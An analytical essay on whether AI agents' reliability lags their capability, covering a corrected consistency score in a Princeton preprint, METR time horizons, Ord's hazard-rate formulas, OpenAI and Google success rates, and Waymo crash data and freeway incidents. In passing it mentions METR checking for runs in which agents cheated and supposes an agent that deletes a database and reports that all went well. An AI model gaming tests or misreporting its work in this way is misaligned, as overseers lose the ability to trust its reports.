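If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, the variance of its results is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The preprint's method multiplied this by 5/4 to get 0.20, then divided by 0.16 to get 1.25. Subtracting that from 1 gave −0.25, which the formula rounded up to 0. Every task with mixed results scored 0 in this way, so an agent that failed once in five runs scored no better on that task than one that failed about half the time. The old score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same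 result. Under the corrected formula, four successes out of five score 0.36.

Four readers spotted the error. Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% when they announced the preprint, but the corrected tracker shows 55% to 87%. The correction explains only part of the change, because the team also added new models and stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers at the same time. Still, quoting the older range makes agents look more erratic than they are. Princeton University reports that the general trend still holds.

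The corrected score is slightly off in the other direction. Five runs can't split evenly, so even an agent that succeeds exactly half the time never scores 0 and would average 0.2. The team reasonably chose to describe the observed runs rather than estimate the agent's underlying success rate, but more runs would give the same erratic agent lower scores.

### Why reliability might lag

Larger models can be less consistent than smaller ones, and one explanation is that they know more ways to do a task. A small model that has to find a booking may always search by passenger name. A larger one might also search by flight, look through past payments or ask the passenger for a reference number, and it may choose differently each time. If some of these methods fail more often than others, the results will vary too. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* gives this explanation, and smaller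 models in the study often matched or beat larger ones on consistency.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because small models also fail more, and failing the same task every time counts as consistency, as it did for Claude 3 Haiku. A fair test would compare models of different sizes on tasks they can all do at least sometimes. Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that control for model size, training data and the software around the model.

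Another explanation is that training rewards average success. A developer who rewards an agent each time it completes a task gives the steady agent and the erratic agent the same total reward, since both succeed 90% of the time. That reward doesn't favour an agent whose failures are easier to predict or one that admits it is unsure. The pattern of improvement fits this explanation. Calibration and rule-following, which developers have reasons to train for directly, improved, while consistency and discrimination mostly didn't. But the team could not confirm the explanation because the companies keep their training methods secret. Rewarding average success can also encourage consistency, since an agent that completes a task half the time can earn more reward by completing it every time.

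Reliability also depends on the kind of task. On the airline tasks, an agent can take only a few sensible actions, so it will probably still get the right result if it slightly misreads a request. On GAIA, the same misreading can send it to a different website, where it finds different facts and bases its next step on them. This would explain why rewording did more harm on GAIA. It also suggests that an employer can get more reliable work from the same model by giving it a narrower job.

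If the lag comes from training, developers may be able to fix it once they measure it. Rabanser and colleagues mention letting an agent try many strategies during development and then having it follow a fixed plan in use. If the lag comes from greater ability, it will be harder to fix, because the same range of methods that makes an agent erratic may also help it when its usual method fails.

### An earlier warning about chatbots

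Lexin Zhou and colleagues made a similar complaint in their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested several generations of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on questions including sums, word puzzles, geography and science. The larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, got more answers right. But they still made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty.

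Older models often gave no real answer when they couldn't handle a question, so the user at least knew to look elsewhere. Newer models avoided fewer questions but more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people asked to check the answers frequently missed the mistakes. Rewording a question made less difference to the newer models, but it still mattered in some cases.

Those models are now several generations old, and they answered questions without using tools or reasoning at length first. The Princeton results are milder, showing slow improvement rather than the decline described in the *Nature* paper's title, and calibration in particular has become much better. The two studies measured different things, so they can't show that a decline turned into a recovery. In both studies, users can't tell which answers to trust. The evidence for this in 2024 was mistakes on easy questions, and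 in 2026 it was discrimination scores on GAIA that were not much better than guessing for some of the most accurate agents.

### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

A critic could say that developers should just keep raising accuracy, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can be completely confident without ever being wrong. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy. They compare it to fairness, since a system that never makes mistakes can't make more of them about one group than another. But they consider the argument almost irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers will keep writing harder ones. Until agents are perfect, some can still be steady and others erratic, and a high benchmark score may fall sharply when the tasks are reworded.

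The critic's argument is stronger than this reply implies, because even imperfect accuracy limits inconsistency. An agent with accuracy a must score at least (2a − 1)² for outcome consistency, however its failures are distributed. That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and rises with each further gain, to 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

High accuracy doesn't limit how much harm the remaining failures can do. An agent with 99% accuracy could still delete a database on the hundredth task and report that all went well. The strongest reason to measure reliability separately is therefore to find out how severe the remaining failures are and whether anyone gets a warning, but the team's overall score leaves out severity.

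Rabanser and colleagues think reliability would stop being an issue for agents that work alone where the stakes are high if their accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent that handled 1,000 requests a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% accuracy and about once every 100 days at 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach this range.

They concede that reliability may still be improving fast, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in the preprint continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think the step from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. This is an informed guess, and their data can't test it because none of the 15 agents is near 99% on these benchmarks.

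### When consistency is unwelcome

The other objection in the appendix is that more reliability isn't always better. A tool that helps a novelist think of plots would be useless if it offered the same plot every time. An agent that always follows the same steps is easier to audit but may get stuck when one is blocked. Training for consistency might also stop a model from discovering better methods.

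Rabanser and colleagues reply that deployers can weight each dimension to suit their own work, or leave it out. This is sensible advice for a company choosing an agent, but it also weakens any claim about reliability in general, because the size of the lag then depends on the job. Most of the inconsistency in a tool that suggests plots does no harm. But an agent that decides refunds may give different answers to two customers in the same position, and the company could face a lawsuit.

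### Two benchmarks and one set-up for each

The team calls its two benchmarks a narrow slice of what agents do. Neither involves medicine, law or running a factory, and agents finish the tasks in minutes, so the study can't show how errors build up over days. With only 26 airline tasks, each one accounts for nearly 4% of the score.

Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond GAIA and τ-bench, but they also show that inconsistency is only part of it. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, gave 18 models a set of routine business tasks. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 52% of the tasks in all five runs and about 60% on the most generous scoring. If that scoring counts any success in the five runs, GPT-5.5 never completed about 40% of the tasks, so most of the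 tasks it didn't complete every time were ones it never completed. Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that agents need more testing, so its figures are weaker evidence than the Princeton scores.

The software around the model may matter just as much. Rabanser and colleagues used one set-up for each benchmark, with fixed tools and a fixed way of calling them, and they say other set-ups could give quite different results. They plan to test commercial ones such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Deployers often improve an agent by changing its set-up so that it retries automatically, follows a procedure or stops to ask a person. Anthropic's lunchroom shop recovered partly because Claudius was given better tools and fixed procedures, so some of the lag that Rabanser's team measured may come from its set-ups rather than the models.

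## The case that reliability will follow as capability grows

People who expect reliability to catch up can accept that today's agents are erratic, because they see this as a stage agents pass through on each kind of task. At first an agent always fails, then it sometimes succeeds, and a few model generations later it nearly always succeeds. On this view, an employer who finds an agent too unreliable for a job needs to wait for better models, but doesn't need a different kind of AI.

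Progress on short tasks supports this view. Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. By the time of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), leading models almost never failed the shortest tasks in METR's tests, though they still couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR thought the agents mostly had the skills for each step but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence.

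This view can also explain part of the flat trend that the Princeton team found. If an agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks, it scores 0.36 for outcome consistency at both 20% and 80% accuracy, so accuracy can rise a long way before consistency improves. This pattern doesn't explain why some very accurate agents are still bad at telling which of their answers are wrong.

### How METR measures a time horizon

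A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to express AI ability in human terms. METR explains how it measures time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt its tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less sensitive to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.

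An agent then tries each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, and METR's staff look for runs in which the agent cheated. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

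Recent models are nearly too capable for METR's test to measure. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. But Lee points out that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few for METR to set an upper limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The same model's horizon was four hours on METR's 80% chart, according to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

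METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about METR's revised figures of January 2026, puts the newer rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts she had made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

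METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could make the result unusable. But the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, agents will eventually succeed 99% of the time at any task they can do half the time.

The 80% horizon has grown faster than some observers expected. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's figure of 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. One reader replied that this was strong evidence against a forecast of four hours by the end of that year, and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by then. Mythos Preview reached four hours early in 2026. METR changed its tasks in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the forecast was off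 by only months.

### How long the delay would be

The length of the wait depends on how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. Forethought's presentation of the work, under the same title, compares the model to radioactive decay, where an atom is equally likely to decay at any moment however long it has already lasted.

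Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. A two-hour task is then like two one-hour tasks in a row, and the agent completes a quarter of those. In general, if T50 is the agent's 50% horizon and t is the length of the task:

chance of success = 2^(−t/T50)

Solving this for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = T50 × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly four hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes and 99.9% of the time only on tasks of about one minute.

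These fractions imply how long higher reliability will take to arrive. To go from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding 99% of the time, an agent needs its horizon to grow 69-fold, or a little over six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 22 months. Reaching 99.9% takes a 693-fold increase, or about 34 months in total. Each further nine takes about another year, because it requires another tenfold increase. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' guess that each such step is about as hard as the one before.

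The wait is much longer if progress slows. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, 99% reliability would trail 50% reliability by about 43 months, and 99.9% would trail it by about 66. The LessWrong post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending and developers can no longer make quick gains by raising that share.

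Progress might also speed up. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about work that calls for judgment.

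### When the risk of failure falls during a task

Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. It adds one number, k:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

Setting k to 1 gives the old formula. When k is below 1, the agent's risk of failing in the next minute drops the further it gets. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6.

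One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some require something the agent can't do, and it fails those early. An agent that has finished most of a task is therefore probably working on one it can do. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since it completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt and never completed another third.

A lower k raises the chance of success on very long tasks but makes near-perfect results on short ones harder to reach. The table shows how much longer the wait for those near-perfect results becomes if k is 0.6 and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

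| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon, k = 1 | Months behind 50%, k = 1 | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon, k = 0.6 | Months behind 50%, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 6 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 22 | about 1/1,160 | 37 |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 34 | about 1/54,000 | 57 |

On these figures, if a job requires 99.9% reliability and AI agents now succeed at it half the time, they would need nearly five years to become reliable enough. Many companies and regulators would have to plan as if this delay were permanent.

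The 80% horizon is the only part of the table comparable with METR's results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model. The figures for GPT-5 and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, come from tdo's post. The results for all three models are based on METR's older set of tasks.

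| Model | 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Predicted, k = 1 | Predicted, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 30 min | 14 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 93 min | 44 min |

The constant hazard rate was too optimistic for all three. The measured figures for o3 and GPT-5 were between the two predictions, but the figure for Opus 4.5 was well below both. Its 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, while its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. If every new model were like this, models would keep succeeding at longer tasks, but the tasks people could hand over with some confidence would stay the same length.

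One model is weak evidence for such a trend. METR thought the upper limit on Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, more than 20 hours, probably reflected noise in limited data. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours also suggests that the stall did not last. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k, which would have explained the wide gap between its two horizons. Hamilton's estimate was instead similar to those for other agents, and Ord wrote that he was "pretty puzzled by this".

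The most encouraging part of Hamilton's analysis for the catch-up view is that k has changed little as models have improved. If k stays the same, the curve stretches towards longer tasks without changing shape, so the 99% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon then stays the same number of months behind the 50% horizon, and no task remains permanently out of reach.

Nobody knows how wide that gap is, though. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and their predictions for very short tasks differ greatly. In one of Ord's examples, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's, a difference equal to about 16 months of progress at the recent rate. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain, and he thinks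 much useful work needs that level of reliability.

People don't do especially well on very short tasks either. Hamilton's estimate of k for the humans who attempted METR's tasks is about 0.37, lower than for the agents. So if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. An agent with a short 99% horizon could therefore still match people on tasks like METR's. The comparison doesn't cover ordinary jobs, where people know the work much better than METR's testers knew the tasks.

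### Success rates on real work at OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, so the best evidence on whether reliability is catching up would come from agents doing real work. OpenAI's internal figures provide some of that evidence. Besides the rise from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI reports that unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. Agents did better on these longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

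The figures also support Ord's change of mind. If the hazard rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Agents that succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks would then succeed on about 21% of the longer ones, but they succeeded on 35%.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A manager who saw only the finished work could easily overestimate how much of it was right.

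Naam, a writer who follows AI forecasts, reads the same kind of data much less favourably. He finds that agents' success rate drops below 80% once tasks take longer than about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the company's own numbers because some failures may not have been the agents' fault. Researchers sometimes gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and sometimes the agents' tools didn't work. He says the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't much change his conclusions.

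The same agents can have an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and still complete nearly half of all tasks that take two to four hours. A rough calculation can treat every task in OpenAI's two groups as having the middle length of its group on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other. A curve of METR's kind drawn through success rates of 46% at the first length and 35% at the second crosses 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes.

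The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since his includes the adjustments and this curve extends to tasks far shorter than any it uses. But the calculation shows that success falls gradually as tasks get longer. When the curve is that shallow, an agent can complete many long tasks and still fail a fair number of short ones. People who can check the results and throw away the bad ones will care about the long tasks it completes, while those who can't will care about the short ones it fails.

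Naam's larger complaint is that the popular charts exaggerate what AI can do at work. He calculates that they overstate the 80% horizon by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He compares the companies' figures with his own estimates of what METR would have found for the same models, not with METR's measurements. He bases the estimates on each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and on a rule of thumb that five points on the index double the 80% horizon. METR's measurement of four hours for Mythos Preview is 15 times OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes, but the two figures are for models from different companies.

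Some of the remaining difference may come from whose working time is used to measure a task. METR says its two-hour tasks are what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and Naam notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. A four-hour task by METR's measure could then take a specialist as little as 24 minutes. If OpenAI and Google estimate task lengths by how long their own specialists would take, that would explain much of the gap, and the agents would be no worse than METR found. The difference would still matter to an employer, who wants to know how much of an experienced employee's time the agent can save.

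The rest probably comes from the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of differences between its tests and real work. A computer scores every task, which tends to exclude tasks that need sensible value judgments. None of METR's tasks involves dealing with other agents, and very few penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. That goes too far, because OpenAI's agents improved on real tasks in the same months, but these differences are a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of office work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

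Reliability could still catch up even if the gap is large. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent rate, and METR found similar exponential growth in other fields from different starting points. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is a more serious objection. He reports that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend. If that continued, the extra wait on real work would keep getting longer.

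Four months of data from one company can't settle this. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Success at each task length will rise more slowly than the agents' ability if staff now hand over harder work, and faster if they have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend. Both companies produced their own figures, and no outsider has repeated the measurements.

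### What would distinguish a delay from a lasting gap

The clearest test would be to give each new generation of agents the same set of real tasks. The 80% and 99% horizons should grow at about the same rate as the 50% horizon if reliability is only delayed, but will grow more slowly if the gap is lasting, as they did for Opus 4.5. The tasks would have to stay secret so that developers could not train on them, and some would have to be very short.

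Short tasks matter most because the formulas in this debate all assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. That may be true of METR's tasks, which state clearly what the agent has to do, but it may not be true in an office, where an agent can fail a one-minute job because it misunderstood the request. If an agent misreads 2% of requests however short they are, it has no 99% horizon, and making it better at long tasks won't give it one.

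The newest models show signs of this kind of failure. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. METR's tests of judgment also found weaknesses. These findings don't show whether misunderstandings are becoming rarer, which we would need to know to tell whether reliability is only lagging behind capability or will stay behind.

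A company could test the predictions of Ord's two formulas. On tasks much shorter than the horizon, each doubling of the horizon should halve the failure rate if the hazard rate is constant, and cut it by about a third if k is 0.6. After a year in which the horizon grows tenfold, an agent that failed 4% of five-minute requests should fail between 0.4% and 1%. If it still fails 3%, and most of the failures are misunderstandings, the company should stop counting on the next model to fix them.

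## The case for deploying imperfect systems within limits

A company whose agent misreads 2% of requests may not have to wait for a better one. It could have a person check the agent's work, let the agent draft emails but not send them, or limit the agent's spending. People who favor deploying imperfect systems within limits think that whether a model is safe to deploy depends on its job and on what happens when it makes a mistake.

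Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, set out a broad version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both changed the world. They argue that treating AI this way leads to fundamentally different safeguards from treating it as humanlike. They discuss how people and AI could divide work, and they make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. Mains electricity can kill, but people live with it because of the safeguards around it, such as insulation, fuses and building codes.

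In slides on the paper, Narayanan writes that there is a big gap between models and products, and that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. The same is true of safety, because a product also includes the model's tools, its permissions and the people who monitor it. Any of these can determine whether a mistake becomes a disaster or only a nuisance.

This view rejects step 3 of the original argument, that AI must have human-level intelligence and grasp human values before it is deployed at all. Its supporters often add that people are imperfect too. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that the public has expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If a job has to be done anyway, an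 AI should be compared with whoever would otherwise do it, not with a perfect worker.

### Whether a car needs general intelligence

Driverless cars are the best available test of step 3, because they do a dangerous job with nobody at the wheel and can be compared with plenty of human drivers. The engineering body SAE International grades cars by how much of the driving they do. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that a Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, needs a driver who stays alert and ready to take over at all times. This is a kind of assistance, but the driver may only be able to correct a mistake after the car has started to make it. A Level 4 system does all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions, so it is automation within limits. A Level 5 system could drive under all conditions, but none exists.

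Applied to cars, step 3 would require at least Level 5. But Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a Level 4 taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to many other cities.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. Kusano and colleagues built their human benchmarks from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes, and sorted the crashes into eleven types. According to Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly less common than among human drivers.

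Waymo has since published figures for a much longer distance, though without peer review. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports results for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo's reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93% |
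| Injury, involving a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 96% |

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the total distance Waymo's cars drove, that is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles, about 96% fewer than the 404 or so expected of human drivers. Allowing only for chance in Waymo's count, 15 crashes would fit a true reduction of anywhere from 94% to 98%, but the real uncertainty is greater because the human rate is also an estimate.

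The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made an independent comparison using crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Its researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes in which the automation was switched off, which left 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. Because human drivers rarely report a scraped bumper, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars driving themselves unsupervised.

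Those cars had travelled about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, who drove about 222 billion miles. That figure is based on only 64 crashes, so chance alone could put the reduction anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, adds that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

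A Waymo car can't run a shop or decide whether to sign an onion contract, but it appears to crash less often than human drivers, who can do both. That is enough to refute step 3 as a general rule. An employer can't conclude from this that an office agent is safe, because a driving system has a much narrower job and years of results on the road.

### Doubts about the comparison

Much of the evidence still comes from the companies. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes, and these can leave out important facts. In a preprint, Jang had a language model judge from the descriptions whether each crash was serious enough to report. In 46% of the 512 crashes whose official form named a police agency, the description never mentioned the police and the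 model judged the crash not serious enough to report. Anyone who relied on the descriptions alone would therefore miss some serious crashes.

Crash records for human drivers have gaps too, which make people look safer than they are. According to IIHS, around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. A company has more to lose by hiding a crash than an ordinary driver does.

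Waymo also chose where to drive. It reports that Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area accounted for more than 70% of its driverless miles up to December 2025. Comparing its cars with human drivers in the same areas corrects for differences between those places and the rest of the country, but it can't show how the cars would perform in a snowy winter. Waymo's advantage varied a lot even among the cities IIHS studied. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though that figure is based on few crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, and that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

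Supporters of deployment within limits can accept most of this. Evidence from surface streets in a few warm cities supports deploying driverless taxis only on surface streets in those cities. Each new city or type of road needs its own evidence.

A subtler problem is that robotaxis often drive empty, so the same collision can hurt fewer people. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 66% of those involving human drivers, 28% of those involving driverless cars, and 44% of those involving driverless cars with a passenger. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless cars and human drivers. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but this part of the reduction isn't evidence of better driving. IIHS's figure for all police-reportable crashes should depend less on empty cars than the injury figures do.

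Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because they are much rarer, so a fleet must drive far more miles to establish its death rate. Waymo's 95% reduction combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show that deaths alone fell by 95%.

*Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion article in Streetsblog USA, objects that a car can be safer on average and still cause serious trouble in an unusual situation. Crash statistics don't include incidents in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. They also leave out near misses, which led to Waymo losing its access to California's freeways in November 2026.

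### Failures that people don't expect

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV called the cars an imminent hazard to public safety, but Waymo said nobody had been injured.

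People had foreseen construction zones and police officers, and new drivers handle both every day, so it is surprising that a car with such a good record fails at them. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says the cars make sophisticated judgments about the road but often "can't understand context".

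AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes the company's recall filing, reports an earlier crash, in May. An officer directing traffic by hand signaled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. When passing traffic briefly hid the officer and the intersection looked clear, the car drove forward into another vehicle, whereas a human driver would have remembered the officer.

Jang's figures support the idea that driverless cars fail differently from people. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between a fifth and just over half as large, depending on the method. So did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the two were equally common. Experience with bad human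 driving is therefore a poor guide to what a driverless car will get wrong.

This gives some support to critics who say that systems without common sense will fail in ways nobody has prepared for. But the crash totals include any injuries caused by these strange failures, and Waymo still has the better record on the streets where it has driven most. Its safety on freeways is less certain, because it only began freeway service in 2025 and a car that enters a work zone at speed could kill several people at once.

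The California DMV followed the approach that the case for limits recommends. It withdrew permission for Waymo's freeway service, which lacked good evidence, but let the company keep carrying passengers on surface streets, as the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states and continued its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

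The same history shows how a limit can fail, since Waymo lifted its own before it had fixed the problem. It paused freeway rides in the spring because of construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and then resumed the rides. According to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite the corrections that followed the earlier ones.

### One fault in every copy

Waymo could recall nearly 3,900 cars at once because they shared faulty software. A fault in a widely used AI system can appear everywhere on the same day, while a bad human driver is a danger on only one road at a time.

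Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail on a typical day. If the failures all come from a shared fault triggered by a rare event, all 1,000 copies fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. The average is the same in both cases, but a company with enough staff to handle ten failures a day will be overwhelmed by 1,000. Something like this happened in San Francisco when robotaxis shut down during a power outage.

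Shared software has an advantage too, since one update can correct every copy. AutoSpies reports that Waymo started sending its cars a fix for the hand-signal problem in mid-September and finished in early November. Nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. A bad update can spread just as fast, so it makes sense to try each one on a few copies first.

Even when a system's failure rate is low, the total number of failures can also rise as its use grows. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added more of them, even though its crash rate per million miles was falling. The city still gains if those cars replace worse human drivers, but if they add trips that nobody would otherwise have made, some of the crashes are extra.

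### When human review saves time

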